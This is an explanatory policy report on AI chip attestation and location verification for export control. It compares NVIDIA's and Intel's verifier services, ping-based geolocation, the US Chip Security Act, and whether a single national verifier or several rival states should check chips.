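# Who Should Check AI Chip Attestations: One National Verifier or a Network Run by Several States

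## What is chip attestation, and what does the verifier do?

AI accelerators are the processors, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. Recent ones hold a secret cryptographic key and can use it to sign statements identifying themselves and the firmware and software they have loaded. In attestation, a device sends such statements and someone else checks them. Cloud customers use it to find out whether a rented machine is the one they are paying for. Governments are interested in it partly for export control. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, but smugglers get round the restrictions, and officials have no dependable way of telling where a chip ends up after its sale. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require such a method; in November 2026 it was still a candidate for inclusion in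 the Senate's defence authorization act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that the same methods could help to monitor a future international agreement on AI.

Whatever the purpose of attestation, a chip sends a report about itself, and someone has to judge it. The manufacturer or one government could do this for everyone, or several states that distrust one another could each run a server that checks the same chips. Comparing these arrangements requires knowing what the server does and which parts of its work a state could safely leave to a rival.

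### The roles

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical conventions, published it as an informational document, not a formal standard. Nobody is required to follow it, but manufacturers do use its terms.

The device is the attester. It produces evidence, which consists of signed statements that no one has judged yet. The verifier is the server or software that checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party is whoever acts on that result, which might be a customer deciding whether to load a valuable model onto the machine or a regulator deciding whether to send an inspector. The verifier depends on an endorser and a reference value provider, both typically the manufacturer. The endorser vouches for the chip's signing key and for the way the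 chip protects it. The reference value provider supplies the reference values, which are the approved measurements of firmware and software that the verifier compares with the evidence. The verifier owner writes the rules for judging evidence, and the relying party owner writes the rules for using results.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. NVIDIA, for example, describes itself in *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* as both endorser and reference value provider for its networking products, which leaves customers free to build their own verifiers.

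A verifier here is a machine or program, never a state. The inspecting party is the state or body that wants assurance about another's compliance, and the inspected party is the state or company whose chips are being checked. Some arms control papers call these parties "Verifier" and "Prover", which can cause confusion.

RFC 9334 describes two ways for results to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the chip sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence, forwards it unread to a verifier and waits for the result. Either way, the relying party needs to trust only the verifier, whose public key it has stored, while the verifier trusts the manufacturer. This is convenient for a bank or a hospital, but a state that takes results from a rival's verifier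 is in a weaker position because it may never see the evidence behind them.

### One check, step by step

To check a GPU in a data centre, a verifier first sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and the chip must include that number in what it signs. If the owner replays a reply recorded before someone changed the firmware, it will contain the wrong nonce and fail the check. A signed timestamp could also show that a reply is recent, but only if the verifier can trust the chip's clock, and many protected environments have no trustworthy clock.

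The nonce shows only that the chip signed its reply after the challenge went out. The measurements in the reply may be older, such as values the machine saved when it last started up, and Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the signer to make sure they are still accurate.

The chip then assembles its evidence by measuring its software. Each measurement is a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the software at all. Code fixed permanently in the device measures the first program to load, that program measures the next one before starting it, and so on, so no program measures itself. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce. Software on the host computer fetches this reply from the GPU and passes it on, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes. The host's owner can therefore withhold a reply but cannot edit it without invalidating the signature.

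A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed. To learn whose key it was, the verifier follows a chain of certificates, each of which is a statement about one key signed with another. The chain leads from the chip's own key to the manufacturer's top signing key, called the root key, whose public half the verifier has stored in advance. This step rules out counterfeits and software that imitates a chip.

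Inspectors could use such a test to detect fake servers. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then having a powered-on chip attest as confirmation. A replica with a printed serial number could pass the first check but would fail the second, because it has no key with which to sign a nonce.

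The certificate chain's reliability depends on the factory's security. Some manufacturing processes generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, so anyone who steals a copy can sign as that chip from anywhere. Generating the key inside the chip removes that risk, but an attacker might still get the manufacturer to certify a key that the attacker controls.

A certificate stays mathematically valid after its key is stolen, so the verifier also checks for revocation, the withdrawal of trust from a key or certificate, by asking the issuer for the certificate's current status. The issuer's reply needs protection against replay too, or an attacker could save an old "good" reply and resend it after the revocation. To detect this, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field that records whether the nonce in the status reply matches the one in the request. Revocation only catches compromises that someone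 has noticed and reported to the issuer, so it doesn't protect against a key that an attacker has extracted without being detected.

By this point the verifier has confirmed that a genuine chip, still in good standing, signed these measurements just now. It then checks whether the measurements are acceptable by comparing them with the reference values. The rule may require an exact match, or it may accept any entry on a list or any value within a range. This check rules out modified firmware and old versions with known vulnerabilities.

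A match means that the chip loaded the listed code, but not that the code deserves trust. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security specifications, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash becomes meaningful only once someone ties it to something real, such as an audit. It adds that an opaque hash offers no meaningful protection against a state that compels a cloud provider to install a compromised build. Two rival states could agree on every hash and still disagree about whether the software contains a back door.

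Finally, the verifier signs a result, which may be a pass or fail, or a list of findings to which the relying party applies its own rules. The signature lets the relying party detect a forged or altered result, but it cannot show that the verifier judged honestly.

### What a passed check leaves open

Attestation covers only chips that respond to the verifier's challenge. A chip won't respond if it is in a crate, has no power or is behind a firewall that blocks the challenge, and the protocol can't distinguish a smuggled chip from a broken one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that location checks like these start working only after a chip is installed and networked, so they miss a diversion during shipping or warehousing until someone plugs the chip in, and may never detect it. The verifier therefore also needs a registry of how many chips exist, who bought them and where they should be,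 so that it can investigate the ones that don't respond. Without a registry, it could report that ten thousand chips passed without knowing whether ten thousand or fifteen thousand exist.

Attestation also assumes that the secret key stays in the chip. Data-centre owners have physical access to their chips for years, and *RFC 9334* includes opening the package and disturbing the power supply or clock among the attacks that a highly protected device must withstand. Once an attacker has extracted the key, a valid signature shows only that the signer has the key, so the verifier cannot learn anything certain about the chip from it.

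This kind of check also does not cover everything that happens on the chip. NVIDIA's result format, for example, covers the GPU's driver and start-up firmware, so a chip can pass both checks while training a model that an agreement forbids.

Attestation can also produce false alarms. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions of dollars to be wrongly rejected, and it wants devices and their connections to become reliable enough that nearly all failures reflect real problems. In a dispute between states, frequent false alarms would also help a cheating state, which could dismiss a real failure as another false alarm.

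### Location from the speed of a reply

None of the steps so far shows where the chip is. For that, most proposals add a landmark server, a machine at a known place that times the chip's reply. It sends a challenge, starts a clock and stops it when the signed answer arrives. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the conversion from time to distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which comes to 200 km per millisecond. So:

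greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

If a signal's round trip between the landmark and the chip takes 10 milliseconds, it can cover at most 2,000 km of fibre, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 km from the landmark. If someone might be using a radio or laser link, it is safer to assume the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

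This distance is an upper bound, because the signal cannot arrive sooner than physics allows but can be delayed by things such as detours, congestion, router queues and the time the chip takes to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre figure, even though the chip has not moved. IAPS traces a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. In a worse case, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. At fibre speed, 356 ms gives a bound of 35,600 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

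A fast reply can therefore clear a chip, but a slow reply is not proof against it, because the machine's operator can always add delay. For this reason, Alpay and Alpay (2026) call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*.

IAPS works through an example using real ping times. A Japanese company registers a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the one-way time is 4.665 ms, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. That area excludes China, though it includes part of North Korea. If the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 ms and the limit rises to 4,848 km. That area covers much of East Asia, including Tokyo, so the authorities cannot conclude that the chip has left Japan, but they have grounds to ask questions because they cannot rule out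 China.

A more cautious bound uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives the honest chip's 4.665 ms a circle with a radius of about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the measurement can no longer rule out that the honest chip is there. IAPS expected such failures to be common, perhaps occurring in more than half of cases. A verifier could instead tighten the bound by learning how slow ordinary internet traffic usually is and assuming that the chip's traffic is no faster. But a smuggler could then lease dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries nobody else's traffic, to beat the ordinary internet and make a distant chip look close. Leasing dark fibre doesn't help against a bound based on the speed of light in fibre, because light in the leased line still covers only 200 km per millisecond.

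Moving the landmark closer is the better way to shrink the circle. Alpay and Alpay measured this with rented GPUs. For a machine in Sofia, with few landmarks nearby, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which excluded New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For another machine, they used a dense worldwide set of probes. The nearest probe recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, which gives a radius of 79 km, and the combined measurements placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. These tests timed replies from the host's network connection, not answers signed by the GPU. Signing adds delay, which would widen the circles somewhat.

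A landmark needs to be nearby to show which side of a border a chip is on. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdańsk, in Poland. A landmark in Gdańsk can distinguish between chips in the two cities only if a chip that is really in Gdańsk responds in less than a millisecond, round trip. IAPS thought that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough for the whole world, most of them close to restricted countries. Avellar and Grunewald cite a running cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which many governments could afford on their own.

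All of this assumes that the landmarks' operator reports their positions and timings honestly, and that the timing and signature come from the same exchange. The timing locates the machine that answered, and the signature identifies the chip. If someone has copied the key out of the chip, a machine near the landmark can use it to send a fast, valid reply while the chip runs in another country.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates a centralized ping-based system, backed by physical inspections, as the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. It also describes significant shortcomings that it says have received too little attention. According to the paper, such a system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. That is a sensible standard for export control, where an agency can send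 its own investigators to follow up a lead. The same ping would be less useful to a treaty partner with no right to investigate on the other side's territory.

### Five powers in one phrase

Running the verifier can combine five powers that different parties could hold: issuing challenges, setting the standard for passing, judging the evidence, storing the records and acting on the result. These powers follow from the roles in *RFC 9334* and from the proposals for AI chips, although the RFC does not list them in this form.

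Whoever issues the challenges decides which chips must answer and how often. Only that party knows directly that the nonce was new, so everyone else has to trust its claim that the chip's answer is recent. Avellar and Grunewald propose dividing this power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, would periodically ask exporters or end users to start the pings, and the chip manufacturers would run the landmark servers.

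The verifier owner and whoever supplies the reference values set the standard. Their choices can decide the result before any evidence arrives. With the same ping, the Tokyo chip passes if the assumed signal speed is 200 km per millisecond and fails if it is 300.

Judging is the most mechanical of the five. Given the same evidence, rules, reference values and revocation data, any correct copy of the software should reach the same answer. But whoever holds the key that signs the results has power over them, because they can sign a pass that the evidence does not support or refuse to sign one that it does. A relying party that never sees the evidence will not know.

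*RFC 9334* does not assign storage to a separate role, and several parties may keep copies along the way. Storage matters a good deal to an inspecting party because old records allow someone to recheck a disputed verdict or notice that a group of chips stopped reporting on the same night. The records are also sensitive. *RFC 9334* warns that attackers can use evidence to find devices that run weak firmware, and a rival could use the records of a whole national fleet to learn roughly how many chips the country has and where they are.

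A verifier's result matters only if someone acts on it. The Trusted Computing Group observes that a verifier has no effect on security if it merely logs attestations where nobody checks them. For AI chips, the possible actions range from opening an investigation to slowing a chip down or disabling it remotely, which IAPS discusses as "region locking". A state might accept a foreign server that verifies its chips but refuse one that can also switch them off.

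CSET would separate some of these powers even in a purely American system. It wants a single entity, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to know where each chip is supposed to be and report any that are elsewhere. It recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

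## Who receives and checks attestations now, and who would under the US bill?

NVIDIA already runs a verification system for its own GPUs. It built the system for customers who want to protect their data and models on rented machines, and no government has a role in it. In 2026, NVIDIA started turning related software into an export-control compliance tool, and Congress came close to requiring some way of checking where exported chips are.

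### NVIDIA's three services

NVIDIA divides the work of checking attestations among three online services. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service is a verifier in the cloud. The Reference Integrity Manifest service publishes the reference values in files that NVIDIA signs. A certificate-status service reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview*, the customer's software collects the evidence and sends it to the remote service, which fetches the matching reference values and compares them with the evidence.

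NVIDIA can use the certificate-status service to make a check fail in two ways. It can revoke the chip's own certificate, or it can revoke the certificate behind a set of reference values for the driver or start-up firmware, which withdraws approval from that software on every chip running it. Intel (2026), whose own attestation service also handles NVIDIA GPUs, publishes a sample result that gives the status of three certificate chains, one for the chip and one for each set of reference values. In the sample, the chip's certificates are valid until the last day of 9999, so in practice only revocation will end them. The certificates behind the reference values expire in late 2027, so NVIDIA will have to keep renewing them for checks to pass.

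A customer that uses the remote service also leaves a record with NVIDIA. The privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service lists IP addresses, each GPU's unique identity and the certificates that identify it. NVIDIA promises to delete this information once it no longer needs it for running the service, security, debugging and troubleshooting, but the notice sets no time limit. An IP address often gives a rough location, so a customer that checks its whole fleet this way may be giving NVIDIA a fairly good record of how many GPUs it has, which ones they are and roughly where they connect from.

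NVIDIA runs the remote service inside an attested enclave, a protected area of a cloud machine, which makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with the checks. But NVIDIA still chooses the reference values used in those checks.

### Moving the judging to the customer

Customers who don't want to send their evidence to NVIDIA have two alternatives. One is the local verifier, a program that collects and checks the evidence on the customer's own machine. NVIDIA doesn't see the evidence, but the program still calls NVIDIA's reference-value and certificate-status services. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* requires the addresses of both services as inputs. Because a certificate-status query must identify the certificate, NVIDIA may still learn that someone is checking a particular chip.

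NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about how much the local verifier depends on the network. *Integration Options* rates the dependency as medium, but also lists "zero network dependencies after setup" as a benefit and recommends the local verifier for air-gapped sites, which have no outside connection. Both descriptions could be true if the customer stores the reference values and status replies in advance.

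Trust Outpost, the other alternative, works roughly that way. The customer runs the whole verifier on its own premises, keeps copies of the reference values and certificate-status data, and can write its own rules for judging evidence. NVIDIA rates it the highest of the three for local control and the hardest to run. It is the NVIDIA product closest to what a state would want from its own verifier, because the evidence can stay on site.

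It would still leave such a state dependent on NVIDIA in two ways. First, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, access requires an agreement with the company. A company subject to US law could hardly promise a rival of the United States that the agreement would last. Second, the stored data goes out of date. If the Outpost updates its copy on Monday and NVIDIA revokes a chip's certificate on Tuesday, the Outpost will keep passing that chip until its next update. More frequent updates shorten that gap but require more contact with NVIDIA.

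NVIDIA gives the remote service its highest security rating and the two customer-run options a slightly lower one. That ranking suits a customer who trusts NVIDIA and worries about break-ins on its own machines. A state that worries mainly about NVIDIA, or about the government that regulates NVIDIA, would probably reverse the ranking.

### Intel's verifier and what it borrows

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's cloud attestation service, relies on NVIDIA by default to judge NVIDIA's GPUs. A customer can send it evidence from an Intel processor together with evidence from up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. Intel judges the processor evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service. It then checks the signature on NVIDIA's result and copies that result into the one Intel signs.

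The arrangement also fails if NVIDIA's service is down or too slow. Intel then returns an error instead of a result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel strongly recommends that customers supply an NVIDIA access key, because without one NVIDIA guarantees no level of service and may limit their requests.

Intel offers a second mode in which it judges the GPU evidence with a locally installed verifier instead of asking NVIDIA for a verdict. The verifier still relies on NVIDIA for everything it compares the evidence with, including reference values and certificate status.

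Intel's attestation service is evidence of how far a verifier can separate from the manufacturer today. Intel is a large chip company and had NVIDIA's cooperation. It can evaluate GPU attestations itself, but it still relies on NVIDIA to establish which firmware is genuine and which keys to stop trusting. A government that installed the same software would rely on NVIDIA in the same way. To end that dependence, it would need access to things that NVIDIA now keeps to itself.

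### Fleet Intelligence

Intel's sample result includes the GPU's model, a unique identifier and the software versions, but it has no field for location. NVIDIA handles location through a different product, Fleet Intelligence, which data-centre operators use to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs.

When NVIDIA was privately demonstrating the location feature in 2025, it planned to let customers decide whether to install it. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional software update, starting with Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than earlier generations. The software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with landmark servers. NVIDIA, which already holds the root key and publishes the reference values, would also run these servers. An NVIDIA official told Reuters to expect about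 the same precision as other internet-based location services.

The choice has since narrowed. NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge. In November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

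Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the records now also feed audits by BIS, the export control agency. The word "audits" suggests that officials examine records after the fact and do not watch a live feed. Each customer can see its own fleet, and NVIDIA, which runs Fleet Intelligence as a managed service, could see every customer's fleet. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is also available as an open-source project. Customers can therefore inspect the published code, but they can learn little from it about what NVIDIA's servers do with the measurements.

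Martin also quotes a vice president at International Computer Concepts, a hardware supplier with a hub in Malaysia, who said his company would readily adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. Even without a law, NVIDIA can make the software a condition of doing business, at least with companies that need its goodwill.

People who hold smuggled chips have no reason to install Fleet Intelligence, so finding those chips would still require a registry of sales. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, while *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone.

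Voltgrid News cites a CSET estimate that location accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A single landmark could give a bound that tight only if the whole round trip took no more than about a third of a millisecond, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre. NVIDIA would need a server very close to the data centre, and the chip would have to reply almost instantly. Most sites will probably get a looser bound.

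### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would give the government its own legal authority over location checks. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects had improved a good deal. The House passed its version of the annual defence authorisation bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By then, lawmakers were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the defence legislation. Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

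On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence authorisation act. Congress has passed such an act every year for more than half a century, but a day after Scott's endorsement the final text of this one was still to come.

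The negotiators had a full version of the bill from June, when Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding it to the House's defence legislation. Under his text, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let someone reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary of Commerce names. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

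### Who could verify

The text does not create a verifier or say who should run one. It lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- regular on-site audits or inventories where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular "attestations" that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable;
- ping-based location checks using a "trusted landmark server";
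- other methods, or combinations, that the Secretary finds convincing.

In the bill, an "attestation" is a company's declaration about its chips. Neither the declaration nor an auditor's inventory has to include a signature from a chip, so Commerce could carry out the Act using only audits and declarations. That might be enough for export control, since Commerce can investigate and punish a company that lies to it. But a rival state would have little to recheck, because it would have only statements from an American company or from an inspector it did not choose.

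Even the ping option leaves the main decisions to Commerce. The bill does not specify what makes a landmark server trusted, or whether NVIDIA, an independent contractor or the department itself should operate it. Its wording would allow both CSET's proposal to give the job to a certified third party and NVIDIA's present system.

The category of reliable entities might in principle include a foreign or international organisation. But the bill also requires continuous, secure control of the chips, from operation to disposal, and it describes that condition only in terms of US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear how anyone else would qualify. A foreign organisation that did qualify would give assurances to Commerce, but the bill gives it no right to see other companies' records.

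### What would trigger a report

The rule for reporting to BIS has changed as the bill has moved through Congress. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) required a licence holder to report promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. By March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed a version with a much broader trigger, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Companies would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone illegally to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Huizenga kept the broad trigger but made the reporting rule optional by saying that Commerce's regulations "may include" it.

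The change of trigger matters for location checks because a slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. In the IAPS example, the resold chip's slow reply was not credible information that the chip was in China, so the 2025 draft might not have required a report. The later wording would require one, because the reply did not confirm that the chip was outside China.

The later wording could also lead to reports about honest owners' chips. The circle for the chip that really was in Tokyo included part of North Korea, which is under a US arms embargo. Under a literal reading of the wording, that ping does not confirm that the chip stayed out of a destination of concern. Commerce would have to decide how much certainty counts as confirmation, and its decision would determine whether BIS received a few reports or thousands.

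### Who would keep the data

Supporters of the bill have answered fears of government surveillance by saying companies would hold the location data. According to the Center for AI Safety, companies would receive this data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and government agencies would get no real-time feed. The organisation adds that chip operators already track each GPU's power use and temperature, which could reveal more about a customer's work than an approximate location would.

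The bill permits that arrangement but does not guarantee it. The account of reporting resembles the 2025 draft, which has a "credible information" test, more than the 2026 versions. Both the 2025 draft and Huizenga's text let the Secretary check a chip's ownership and location directly and keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip. Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary could also demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips. If Commerce used these optional powers fully, it would have a central register of America's advanced chip exports, but the data could stay with the companies if it used none of them.

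Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, wants the register to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. The bill makes no provision for that and names no foreign government, treaty body or international organisation as a recipient of the data. Commerce would consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and report to committees of Congress on which mechanisms to use.

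The bill's one provision on foreign law requires Commerce's proposed regulations to explain how the requirements would work in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws, which restrict how data may leave the country. The regulations must also allow for new approaches where necessary. A host country might use this provision to argue for keeping records on its own territory, although the bill doesn't guarantee it access to them.

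For a treaty partner, a larger gap is that Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. Tracking only American chips abroad makes sense for export control, but another state could not use the system to check American compliance with a shared limit.

The bill also does not ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety, which supports it, writes that it "explicitly forbids" them. The clause the Center relies on says only that nothing in the bill may be construed to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing.

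### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to the Center for AI Safety, which disputes these arguments, trade associations also wanted the technology validated at global scale before it was required. They argued that air-gapped data centres could not comply, and the Information Technology Industry Council warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive.

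NVIDIA's representatives seem to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The company's announcement of 30 November is separate evidence of that confidence, since it would be unlikely to require its foreign customers to use a tool that it thought could not work.

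Some of the objections still hold. Fleet Intelligence runs on the machines of cooperative customers, so its use there doesn't show how well it would work against owners who want to deceive it. The bill lets air-gapped sites comply through audits and company declarations, but these produce no chip evidence for a second verifier. The competitiveness argument depends on how foreign buyers react. Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they place an undue burden on American companies and certain other conditions hold.

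Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. Whoever ran the check could stop a chip from working, a power that neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act now gives anyone.

### How the five powers divide

The table shows who would hold each power. Its entries for the Chip Security Act follow Huizenga's text, which leaves Commerce to assign several of these powers.

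| Arrangement | Issues challenges | Sets the standard | Judges | Stores the records | Acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's remote service | Customer's software | NVIDIA, through reference values and revocation | NVIDIA | NVIDIA; customer can keep the signed result | Customer |
| NVIDIA's local verifier | Customer's software | NVIDIA, through reference values and revocation | Customer | Customer | Customer |
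| Trust Outpost | Customer | NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data, plus the customer's own rules | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Intel Trust Authority, for GPUs | Customer's software, through Intel | NVIDIA, through reference values and revocation | NVIDIA by default; Intel with the local verifier | NVIDIA by default; customer can keep the signed result | Customer |
| Fleet Intelligence at non-US neoclouds | Software on the customer's machines, timed against NVIDIA's servers | NVIDIA, applying US export rules | NVIDIA, with BIS auditing | NVIDIA and customer; records go to BIS audits | NVIDIA through its sales and partnerships; BIS through enforcement |
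| Chip Security Act | Unassigned; Commerce may verify directly | Commerce | Unassigned; could be auditors, approved companies or a landmark operator | Unassigned; Commerce may keep a central record | Commerce, under export control law |

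## Why choose a single national or company verifier, and why might a rival reject it?

Under both NVIDIA's current services and the US bill, an American company or agency decides what counts as a pass. Anyone trying to stop smuggling has good reasons to want that, but a rival government that had to rely on the results would see such concentrated control as a danger. China has already objected to the prospect of American chip tracking.

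### The case for one verifier

AI chips often change hands several times before anyone uses them. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's September study, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip might pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common route in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. If each seller answered only for its own customer, the trail would end at the defunct shell company.

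This is why CSET wants a single entity to stay responsible for each chip, however many owners it has had. That entity would need to know when chips are resold. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested in 2025 that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

A central verifier can also act quickly and consistently. When NVIDIA revokes a stolen key, the verifier can reject that key at its next check. If five verifiers update their lists of revoked keys on different days, a smuggler can use the slowest one. The verifiers might also apply different rules, such as how fast they assume signals travel, and an owner could choose the most lenient verifier. Both problems arise only if a pass from any one verifier is enough.

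Secrecy is a weaker argument for a single verifier. Smugglers would like to know how often the pings come and how slow a reply must be before someone investigates, and each additional operator could leak those details. But smugglers can learn some of this by experimenting with their own chips, and knowing a landmark's address does not let a chip's reply travel faster than light.

Many governments could afford their own landmark servers, so cost is not a strong reason to exclude a second state. A central verifier saves more on other work, such as keeping the register and investigating leads. CSET describes the overall cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial".

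### How CSET reached its recommendation

CSET's researchers judged ways of locating chips by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

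The researchers compared the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

That is a strong result, but the number of scenarios matters less than the assumptions they share. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise warned that such figures depend on how much smuggling goes undetected, and that it makes a big difference whether that share is 50% or 90%.

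The CSET study recommends first letting companies choose their own methods, so that industry can develop and test them. After a trial period, BIS could require the method that worked best or keep the rules flexible. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, which would spare chip designers from gathering evidence about their own customers.

CSET's system is "centralised" because it addresses a problem within one country's export controls. BIS writes the rules, certifies the operator, receives the leads and can punish violators. It doesn't matter much that the operator depends on BIS, because BIS wants the truth. Under a treaty, however, the United States would itself be inspected, so an operator that depended on BIS would be checking the government that certified it.

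Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, treats checks between states as a separate subject and argues that research and policy changes now could lower the costs and security concerns of later agreements. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* moves further from the single-verifier model. It proposes using repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring to verify compliance with rules agreed between the United States and China. The only parts of the system that either side would have to trust are some analogue components that both can inspect.

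### False results and selective disclosure

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit their AI chips, and an operator certified by BIS ran the only verifier. CSET assessed its system for export control, not for this use, so we have to infer the problems China would face from how attestation works.

The operator could lie about a result, for example by signing a pass for an American chip that had failed. Published code would let China work out the correct verdict, but only if China also had the chip's evidence, the reference values and the revocation data. An outside auditor could recheck a sample of stored evidence in the same way.

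Neither remedy works well for location, because the chip signs its reply but the landmark's clock times it. An operator who added 10 milliseconds to the recorded round trip would widen the circle by 1,000 km. Rechecking the chip's signature would not reveal the change, so an auditor would need its own landmark to catch it. A certified third party would help only if China had a say in certifying it.

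Selective disclosure is harder to spot because every result China receives may be true. The operator might report 40 Chinese chips that are out of place and say nothing about 400 American ones. Publishing the verifier's code would not help, since the code shows how the verifier reaches a verdict, not which verdicts the operator passes on. An audit could fix this if the auditor saw all the records and could tell that none were missing, which is the purpose of tamper-evident logs. An operator appointed by both states would have less reason to hide results, but China would still want the audit.

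### Withdrawal of service and intelligence collection

In a crisis the operator could stop sending challenges or refuse to sign results. New American sanctions could force it to do so by forbidding it to serve Chinese data centres. China would then lose its proof of compliance, and if chips needed a recent pass to keep working, as under the licensing bill that Foster plans, it could also lose the use of the chips.

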